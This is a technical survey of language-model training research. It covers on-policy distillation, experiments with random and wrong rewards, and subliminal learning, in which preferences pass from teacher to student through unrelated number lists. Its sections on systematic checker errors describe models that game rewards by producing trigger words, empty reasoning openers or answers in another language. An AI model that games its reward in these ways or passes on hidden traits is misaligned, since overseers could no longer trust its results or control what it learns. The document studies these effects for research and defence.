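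A stronger teacher can also give the student abilities that it did not learn from its own rewards. A Qwen3 model that started at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME competition reached 67.6% with reinforcement learning, which took 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4% with on-policy distillation, which took 1,800. Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a similar model from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. They estimate that this took 9 to 30 times less compute than more supervised training would have, though they extrapolated the supervised figure. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 alongside Qwen3 as models whose public reports describe this method or close variants.

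On-policy distillation also narrowed the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. A rank-32 LoRA trailed by 13% after supervised training and by 6% after distillation. This suggests that the required rank doesn't depend only on the number of bits per episode. If it did, distillation's dense feedback should have put a small adapter at a clear disadvantage.

In another test, Thinking Machines trained the student on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step. The student roughly matched the teacher on AIME, a maths competition. One problem can't contain the solutions to a whole competition, so the teacher's scores must have conveyed, or brought out, a more general way of working.

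*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student have compatible patterns of reasoning and the teacher has capabilities the student has not already met in training. A higher benchmark score is not enough. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues found that the usual objective makes outputs less varied and gives unstable signals where the teacher is uncertain. The teacher also can't reinforce tokens that the student never produces, so Thinking Machines began with supervised training when the student lacked the relevant knowledge.

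They used this combination to train Qwen3-8B on company documents. Training on documents alone raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. Training on a mixture with 30% chat data gave scores of 36% and 79%, respectively. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised these scores to 41% and 83%, although the distillation prompts were unrelated to the company.

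Supervised fine-tuning made Qwen3-32B worse at following instructions even when Thinking Machines trained it on its own replies, which contained nothing new for it to learn. On average, the first update from such data is zero, but any finite batch over-represents some replies by chance, so each step changes the model slightly. The fixed replies then no longer match what the model would write. On-policy distillation can correct this drift because it samples new replies from the model at every step and scores them against a fixed teacher.

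## Experiments with random and wrong rewards

To measure how much a correct reward adds, an experimenter has to repeat the training with a reward that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. Few training studies include this control. When researchers tried it on one popular maths model, the model improved almost as much as it had with correct rewards.

### The Spurious Rewards study

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. The table shows the gains they reported.

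| Reward | What earns the point | Gain (points) | Gap to correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the right answer | 29.1 | – |
| Majority vote | Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 2.0 |
| One example | Matching the right answer, with one training problem | 26.0 | 3.1 |
| Incorrect label | Matching a wrong answer | 24.1 | 5.0 |
| Random | Chance alone | 21.4 | 7.7 |
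| Format | Using the required format | 13.8 | 15.3 |

Spurious rewards often did not improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, adds that some of these models got worse and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, and random rewards produced a gain of 21.4. The difference of 7.7 points, about a quarter of the correct-reward gain, is the counterfactual effect of the reward being correct rather than random. Compared with other rewards, the effect of correct rewards ranges from 2.0 to 15.3 points.

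The 7.7-point difference between the gains from correct and random rewards is more reliable than the estimate that correctness accounts for a quarter of the gain. Both gains are measured from the same starting score, so an error in that score changes the share but not the difference. The starting score may well have been too low. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. If the starting score was too low by that much, correct rewards added 9.7 points and random ones 2.0, and correctness accounts for about four fifths of the gain.

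The 7.7-point difference is also rough. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and runs with random rewards can vary widely. Random rewards also keep changing the weights on problems that the model nearly always solves, where correct rewards rarely cause an update. If these extra updates do any damage, the 7.7 points are too high. Finally, the model can gain 21.4 points without correct rewards, but in the run with correct rewards, the reward may still have produced part of that same improvement.

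### Clipping

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to the clipping rule in GRPO. The training program samples a batch of outputs, records each token's probability, and may then make several updates from it. With a clip range of 0.2, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times the recorded value, and a negative advantage stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

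Suppose a token has a recorded probability of 0.90 and a coin flip decides the sign of its advantage. If the advantage is negative, updates lower the probability until it reaches $0.8 \times 0.90 = 0.72$, where clipping removes any further downward push. If the advantage is positive, the limit is $1.2 \times 0.90 = 1.08$, which no probability can reach, so clipping never removes an upward push. Because both signs are equally likely, the remaining pushes raise the token's probability on average. For a token at 0.10, the limits are 0.08 and 0.12, so clipping can remove pushes in both directions. The upper limit is out of reach only for tokens with recorded probabilities above $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. Over many batches, the policy could therefore concentrate on what it already tends to write.

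Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it. During training with spurious rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. This shift alone probably can't explain the whole gain of 21.4 points. At most 35% of answers changed to code, so at least 61% of those changes would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

Clipping also isn't necessary for a gain. It has no effect on the first update from a batch, when every token still has its recorded probability. Mao and colleagues made only one update per group. In their main experiments, 0.24% of 434,000 training steps had any token outside the clip range, and in an earlier set of 55 runs none did, yet some models still improved with random rewards. They point out that Shao and colleagues also had occasional successes without clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and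 colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the size of the clipping effect and argues that the effect provides no useful learning signal. Clipping may have contributed to the original result, but something else must also be able to produce gains from random rewards.

### Test problems in the pre-training data

Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen MATH-500 and training made it better at recalling the answers. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they completed the rest word for word.

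| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after Qwen2.5, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's pre-training data contained many of the older problems, since a model that can sometimes guess the end of a problem could do so on newer competitions too.

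Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards by generating new arithmetic problems with random numbers and operations. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, beyond what the researchers took to be the base model's ceiling. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. The researchers conclude that contamination, rather than general mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards.

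The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Long calculations with many-digit answers require different skills from word problems, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 may be useless for the calculations. Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 only raised the model to the score it had before training when tested without a chat template. This part of the gain, like the template effect that Liu and colleagues found, needn't involve remembering answers.

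*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the memorised answers inside the network. It changes activity in different layers and traces retrieval of these answers to the middle layers, while later layers adapt to the retrieved signal. But it treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it can't show what share of the gain came from memory.

Some gains occur without leaked answers. In some runs, Mao and colleagues obtained large improvements in OLMo-2-7B with random rewards on newly generated word problems. The model had seen similar problems during its later training, so it may have known the method, but it could hardly have memorised the answers.

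### Model strength and falling entropy

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards improve Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen, and argue that stronger models benefit more. They prove that clipping lowers the policy's entropy, which makes its outputs more predictable. More predictable outputs can be more or less accurate. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and becomes certain of its most common answer, its accuracy on that question rises to 100%. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, its accuracy falls to zero.

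However, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, and they reject falling entropy as a sufficient cause. Falling entropy also can't easily explain gains in greedy accuracy, which counts only the answer formed by taking the most likely token at every step, because making those tokens even more likely doesn't change the answer.

Chen and colleagues propose that a strong model produces fewer wrong outputs for a random reward to reinforce by accident. This explains why random rewards might do less damage to a strong model, but it is a weaker explanation of why they would improve one. The results also conflict with experiments they cite by Oertell and colleagues, in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm. Chen and colleagues tested mainly on MATH-500, so contamination remains a concern for their Qwen results.

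Mao and colleagues found that the gain from random rewards depended on both the starting model and the quality of the outputs it learned from. They compared an OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training with one from shortly afterwards, early in mid-training, a stage that uses more carefully selected text. In each comparison, both models learned from the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, so the same mistakes were rewarded by chance. With outputs from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With outputs from the later checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

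### Random rewards as a probe

Mao and colleagues therefore use training with random rewards to measure what a model is close to being able to do. They define a model's *reachability* as the highest average score that training can achieve from its current weights $\theta_0$ within a budget $B$:

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal A}\; \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal A_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is any training procedure from an allowed set, $U$ is the randomness in training and $J$ is the score. If the allowed procedures use no information about correct answers, the average gain from random rewards is a lower bound on how much the model could improve without such information.

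They applied this to OLMo-2 checkpoints from different points in development, with 500 training steps on generated word problems. The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged over four runs for correct rewards and eight for random rewards.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.5% | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
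| End of pre-training (3,896 billion) | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 | 75.2 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 | 26.8 | 59.1 |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5% | 78.9 | −6.7 | 85.6 |

Mao and colleagues call the first three stages dormant, receptive and autodidactic (self-taught). Correct rewards become effective long before random ones do. Accuracy before training doesn't show this change, since two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached averages of 5% and 31% when trained with correct rewards.

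The "autodidactic" label should be used with caution. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. The runs with correct and random rewards also differed in one other training setting, so the differences in the table don't perfectly isolate the effect of the reward.

A coin-flip reward can change a model because a single run doesn't average over all possible flips. Swapping every 0 and 1 in a group reverses all its advantages, so the expected gradient is exactly zero. But its covariance is

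$$\text{Cov}(\hat g) = \frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,F(\theta)$$

for groups of $G$ outputs, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Each run therefore wanders, and it moves most in directions that strongly affect the policy. Some of these movements bring out a useful habit and others damage one.

The prompt influences which habits a training run can bring out. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% accuracy on real questions, but average accuracy fell to 17.5%. Four runs gained more than 10 points, and eight ended at or below 5%. When the researchers also removed the instruction, every score stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

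Reporting only the best run can therefore reverse the conclusion. With ordinary maths questions, 32 runs from the same checkpoint averaged 14.0%, a loss of more than 6 points, but the best run reached 78.0%, a gain of more than 57. The conclusion reverses even though choosing one of 32 runs conveys at most 5 bits of information.

The scoring method also affects these results. The main score accepts a number from almost anywhere in the output, and falls back on the last number if no answer is marked. In the scan of checkpoints, 15 runs with random rewards ended at 50% or more by this measure. Under a stricter score that required the answer on its own marked line, all 15 fell below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero. Some gains may come from changes in how the model ends its output. One untrained OLMo-3 checkpoint scored 15.5% on its full output but 53% when the researchers cut off the output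 before the model began another question.

### Random errors in a checker

Real reward checkers usually fall between perfect and random. Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong outputs and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, and these errors are otherwise random. A right output then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

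A perfect checker has $J = 1$, a coin flip has $J = 0$, and a checker that rewards only wrong answers has $J = -1$. If GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the checker's errors multiply the average gradient by exactly $J$. Learning slows when $J$ is between 0 and 1, stops on average when $J$ is 0, and reverses when $J$ is negative.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives $J = 0.2$. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. At 50% flips, where $J$ is zero, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is still 0.4, so the result depends on the gradient's noise as well as its average. If flips are independent and the noise stays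 about the same, a run with $J = 0.2$ needs roughly $1/0.2^2 = 25$ times as many outputs to estimate the gradient's direction as reliably as a run with clean rewards.

The effect of errors at a given $J$ also depends on which kind is more common. In coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, models scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At $J = 0.3$, they scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances.

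### Systematic errors

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the output, such as a word or a format. They can be much worse than random errors because training can make that feature more common. Suppose a checker accepts any output that contains the word "python", and the model passes 60% of the time. An output with this word always earns 1, so its advantage is about +0.4 whether or not the answer is right. Training therefore makes the word more common, and soon nearly every output earns the same reward. The reward variance then falls towards zero, and the reward no longer favours right answers.

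Egashira and colleagues built an error like this into arithmetic tasks, and Gupta and Joshi report the results. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much advantage the trigger gave. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too little advantage for training to reinforce it.

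Similar failures occur when language models are the judges. In one experiment, the judge accepted reasoning openers with nothing after them, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Systematic rejections can shape behaviour too. When a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

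Error rates measured before training don't reveal this danger. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J \approx 0.90$. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so $J \approx 0.50$. The judge's errors would mainly slow training down if they were all random, but if the policy can learn to trigger wrong acceptances, the share of wrong answers accepted can rise far above 33.6%.

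Some systematic errors give the policy nothing to exploit. Zhu and Kang trained models using wrong labels taken from the models' own mistakes. Accuracy over five maths benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean labels when 10% of labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Like the Spurious Rewards result, the small loss with entirely wrong labels suggests that much of the usual gain doesn't depend on correct labels.

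### Choosing controls

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The survey recommends testing more than one model family, adding baselines with random and format rewards, and using benchmarks newer than the model. Researchers should also look for the best prompt for the untrained model and report the average over several runs.

A coin-flip reward is a simple control, but shuffling the real rewards among the outputs in each group would match normal training more closely. Shuffling would change only which output gets which reward. Each group would keep its number of successes, so problems that the model always or never solves would still cause no update.

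Researchers need to run random-reward controls on the model and task they care about, because the effect of correct rewards varies widely. Reward correctness accounted for 7.7 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500, but for about 86 points in the last OLMo-2 checkpoint on new word problems, where random rewards lowered average accuracy.

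## Experiments in which traits pass through unrelated data

Supervised training can teach a model something that its target texts don't appear to contain. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave one copy of a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy on those lists. The second copy came to favour owls too, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

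### The number experiment

The researchers give the first model, called the teacher, a trait through a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love owls." They then show the teacher a few numbers and ask it to add up to ten more, each with at most three digits. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The second model, the student, starts from the same weights as the teacher and learns to reproduce the remaining replies, but its training data leaves out the system prompt. The researchers then ask the student 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word" and count how often it names the owl.

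A control student trains on numbers that the same model generated without the owl instruction. The difference between the two students is the effect of that instruction.

Trait transfer through unrelated data can be strong. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A student with a rank-1 LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. They report each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so these figures are closer to maximums than to typical results.

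Hidden references to the animal don't seem to explain the effect. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, added a language model that checked the lists for anything associated with cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer code. The preference still passed to the student. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that in the original study, language-model judges couldn't find the trait in the data, and neither could a model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers across all the replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that this sharply reduced the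 effect in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

The numbers are unrelated to owls only in the sense that a reader can't see a connection. By the data-processing inequality, no student could acquire the teacher's trait from them if they were statistically independent of it. A list of ten three-digit numbers can carry about 100 bits, so 10,000 lists can carry about a million, while identifying one animal out of 55 takes fewer than 6. Even if each list carried only a thousandth of a bit about the animal, the lists together could be enough to identify it.

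### The theorem for one small step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that suggests why it matters whether teacher and student share their starting weights. Let $\theta_0$ be those weights, and suppose a little training moves the teacher to $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta_T$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output scores with respect to its weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's scores then change by about $\varepsilon J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared distance between its scores and the teacher's, its weights change by

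$$\Delta_S = \eta\,\varepsilon\,J^\top J\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap with the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T = \eta\,\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. With many inputs, the overlap between the step and the change is a sum of squared lengths, so the result holds for any inputs. If the student instead reduces its KL divergence from the teacher's token probabilities, the Fisher matrix replaces $J^\top J$, and the overlap still can't be negative. If the teacher's change was a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

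Suppose a tiny model has two weights, $u$ and $v$. Its score for "owl" is $u+v$, and its score for a certain number is $u$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights by 0.1, so its owl score rises by 0.2 and its number score by 0.1. A student that learns to match the teacher's number score raises $u$ by 0.1. Its owl score therefore rises by 0.1, half the teacher's gain, although its data contained nothing about owls. If a student's number score were $-u$ instead, matching the same rise would lower $u$ by 0.1, and its owl score would fall by 0.1.

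*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that the step necessarily moves the student towards the teacher. That is slightly too strong, because the overlap is zero if the teacher's training doesn't affect its outputs on the student's inputs.

The theorem also covers only one step from the shared starting point. After that step, the student computes its gradient at new weights, and the proof does not rule out a negative overlap. The proof does not cover Adam either, which moves every weight by about the same amount on its first step. If $\Delta_T = (1, 2)$ and $J = (3, -1)$, a plain gradient step along $(3, -1)$ has an overlap of $3 - 2 = +1$ with the teacher's change, but Adam's first step, along $(1, -1)$, has an overlap of $1 - 2 = -1$.

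In the main number experiment, the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, so its weights never change. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that got their trait through fine-tuning, and Cloud and colleagues found that these teachers can also pass it on.

### The overlap over a whole training run

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) measures what happens after the first training step. It uses a toy experiment from the original study, based on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The teacher and student start as identical small networks with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student sees only images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs. Over 100 runs, the student then recognised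 digits with an average accuracy of 55% (range 26% to 76%), compared with 10% for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient that would improve digit recognition. The cosine similarity between the two was positive in 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a space with about 270,000 dimensions, one for each of the network's weights, typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.002 in magnitude, whether positive or negative. The student trained for about 300 steps, so many small effects could add up.

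To test whether the overlap caused the learning, the researchers removed the part of each gradient that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the overlap matters, but they removed the overlap only when it was positive, so the steps that made digit recognition worse remained. Removing it in both cases would give a cleaner estimate of its effect.

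They also tried liminal training, a proposed defence that penalises KL divergence from the starting model and then gradually relaxes the penalty. It reduced the overlap in the first of five passes over the data, but the student still reached 49%.

### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers teachers whose weights never change. As a language model processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers that shifts the model's behaviour when added to the activations, for example towards talking about cats. Blank and colleagues averaged the difference that the cat prompt makes to the teacher's activations and found that adding this average to the model's activations largely reproduces the prompt's effect. They also showed that fine-tuning a student on the numbers the teacher generated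 shifts the student's activations in a similar direction.

The vector makes the model favour cats. It also changes which numbers the model writes, in ways that are specific to that model and have no meaning. The student learns to reproduce the vector from these numbers, so it also comes to favour cats.

Several tests support this. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference passed to the student. Undoing the student's shift along the vector it had learned removed more than half of its new preference. Across 16 animals, the strength of steering correlated with the strength of transfer at 0.75. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training on the numbers produced the preference. Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers without showing any recognisable trait, which suggests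 that a student can learn a great deal about its teacher's activations with no visible change in its preferences.

In these experiments the preference passed under LoRA with Adam, but not under full fine-tuning in any of three models, or under plain gradient descent, even when the loss fell about as low. Blank and colleagues traced the failure under plain gradient descent to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients. These gradients dominate the plain gradient steps and obscure the weak signal along the vector, whereas Adam scales them down.

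### Noise in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between the animal and the numbers is meaningful. If it is, a model that prefers cats might, for example, write more nines. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful link, but the effect became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that accidental structure in the weights, which teacher and student share, carries much of the signal. They didn't test whether sharing the noise matters by giving teacher and student different noise. They also acknowledge that the result doesn't prove that accidental structure carries most of the signal in an unaltered model.

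This fits the idea that a vector has meaningless effects on numbers, but another of their results contradicts Blank and colleagues. When Hadley and Gultepe biased the teacher with a steering vector, the student's activations shifted along that vector. When they used a system prompt instead, the students' activations showed little of this shift, even though the students' preferences changed by a comparable amount or more. They also trained a single steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, but it did not reliably transmit the preference.

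Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups defined the vector. Blank and colleagues computed it from the system prompt's effect on the model as it was about to write numbers. Hadley and Gultepe used prompts such as "Tell me about cats", so their students could have reproduced the system prompt's effect without matching that vector. This wouldn't explain why the directly trained vector failed, but Hadley and Gultepe trained it at only one layer of each model, and the two groups ran their main tests on different models.

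### The optimiser's stored state

In *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, Xu (2026) asked where the teacher's influence resides after the student stops seeing its numbers. He trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one on an owl teacher's numbers and one on ordinary numbers, then continued training both on the same new data. For each weight, the Adam optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients (the first moment) and one of their squares (the second moment), which sets the scaling. When Xu copied only the first moment from the owl run into the other run, the model's weights and outputs did not change at first, but a difference in the weights grew over the following updates. Copying the weights and the first moment together reproduced nearly all of the later difference between the two runs, while copying the second moment alone reproduced almost none of it.

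Later training also determined whether the stored influence made owls more or less likely. Xu ran the same pair of stored states through three continuations designed to respond differently. He measured how much more likely owl answers were than reference answers, in nats, compared with the control run. The average effects were $-0.66$, $+0.01$ and $+0.66$. With 42 ordinary continuations, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. The models were small and the continuations short, so the results don't show how often a strong preference would reverse in practice.

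Blank and colleagues attribute transfer to Adam's scaling, which depends on the second moment, while Xu finds the recent signal mainly in the first moment, Adam's other stored average. Both could be right, since scaling could determine how strongly the signal enters training and the first moment could hold it until later updates add it to the weights. But stored averages can't be necessary for transfer in general, because plain gradient descent has none and, in Xu's analysis, adds the signal directly to the weights.

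### Conflicting results

Researchers disagree about whether transfer needs LoRA or an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA.

| | Plain gradient descent | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, small image networks | Transfer, even after one step | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues, 10,000 lists | No transfer | No transfer |
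| *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* | About as much as with Adam | No transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | Transfer with 100,000 lists | Transfer with 500,000 lists |
| Tang and colleagues, Pythia-160M | Transfer | Transfer |

The amount of data explains much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning barely transmits the preference with 25,800 lists but transmits it strongly with 500,000. Repeating a small set is less effective than adding new lists. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, students with high-rank LoRAs still showed less of the preference than similar students after two passes over 25,800, although they had processed nearly eight times as many examples. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small set, but that with a large set it is simpler to learn what all the lists have in common, which includes the teacher's bias.

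The claim that the effect is a by-product of LoRA rested partly on a comparison of ranks at a single learning rate, in which middle ranks transmitted the preference best. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted it best.

Some results still conflict. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the success with plain gradient descent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports almost no transfer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in Hadley and Gultepe's experiments the same model named the target animal nearly every time after training.

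Shared starting weights are also less strictly necessary than the original study suggested. Tang and colleagues trained many students from versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and counted how many gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their pre-training data, 19% passed, far more than chance would produce, but the median gain was only 0.8 points.

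Pythia's numbers may also carry the signal more simply, through how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, and these still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference. In OLMo models with a billion parameters, the share was only 5% to 36%, closer to the result of the shuffling test in GPT-4.1 nano.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student writes. Preferences passed between different models this way about as well as within one model. But it is less clear that this signal is unrelated to the trait, because the teacher's probabilities cover every possible next token, including animal names. When Tang and colleagues left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss, transfer within one model fell sharply, and transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost disappeared.

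### The trait-transfer matrix

Most of these experiments check only whether the student acquires the teacher's own trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also measure what happens to other traits. Their *trait-transfer matrix* has a row for each teacher trait $z$ and a column for each answer $z'$ that the student might give:

$$\text{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{student of } z}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before training}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

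Here $q$ is a question such as "What's your favorite color?" Suppose a student is trained on numbers generated by a teacher that prefers emerald, and its probability of answering "green" rises from 2% to 6% while its probability of answering "emerald" rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The entry for green is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and the entry for emerald is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a related trait has transferred more strongly than the teacher's own. Zhao and Zhong observed this pattern with emerald and green.

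The researchers tested 30 cities, 30 animals and 30 colours, and also replaced the numbers with other material such as chemical symbols, maths solutions and code. The teacher's trait gained the most in 25% of 900 cases, compared with about 3% if the ranking of the 30 answers were random. In the other 678 cases, another answer gained more. Some of these gains may be unrelated to the teacher's trait, because training on any numbers might make certain answers more common. Subtracting row and column averages removes such shared changes. After this correction, related traits still gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 experimental conditions.

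These clusters are evidence against the strongest form of the non-semantic account. Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the teacher works almost like a random network, so prompts about tigers and lions needn't produce similar numbers. Zhao and Zhong found that a teacher's numbers tended to strengthen another trait more if a prompt for that trait would have changed the numbers in a similar way. The correlation was 0.63 for colours and 0.36 for animals. The effect of adding the prompt's vector to the untrained model was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.48. Even if the link between an animal and particular numbers is arbitrary, prompts about similar animals can still produce similar numbers if they shift the activations in similar ways.

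### The learner's part in the result

What a model learns from a training signal therefore depends on the model's weights and optimiser as well as on the content of the data. After training on the same 25,800 lists, the student with a rank-1 LoRA had a strong preference for cats, while the fully fine-tuned student had almost none. Extra capacity can't explain the difference, because the LoRA student had less room to store information.

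Other limits on training had the same effect. Penalties on the size of the weight changes let rank-256 students acquire a preference that they otherwise barely picked up from 10,000 lists. Feng and colleagues also tested logit-linear selection, in which researchers take existing pairs of preferred and rejected replies, keep those in which an owl prompt most increases the model's relative preference for the preferred reply, and train a student on them with DPO. This selection alone can transmit the liking for owls. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model increased the transfer, so a developer can't assume that keeping a model close to its starting point will block unintended traits.

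Transfer also depends on the student's stage of pre-training. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, teachers taken from step 2,000 of pre-training passed their preference to students from much later steps. Teachers from later steps had stronger preferences but passed almost nothing to students from step 2,000. In the number experiments, a statistical model explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer between Pythia checkpoints. It multiplied a factor for the teacher's checkpoint by a factor for the student's, with a correction for how close the two checkpoints were.

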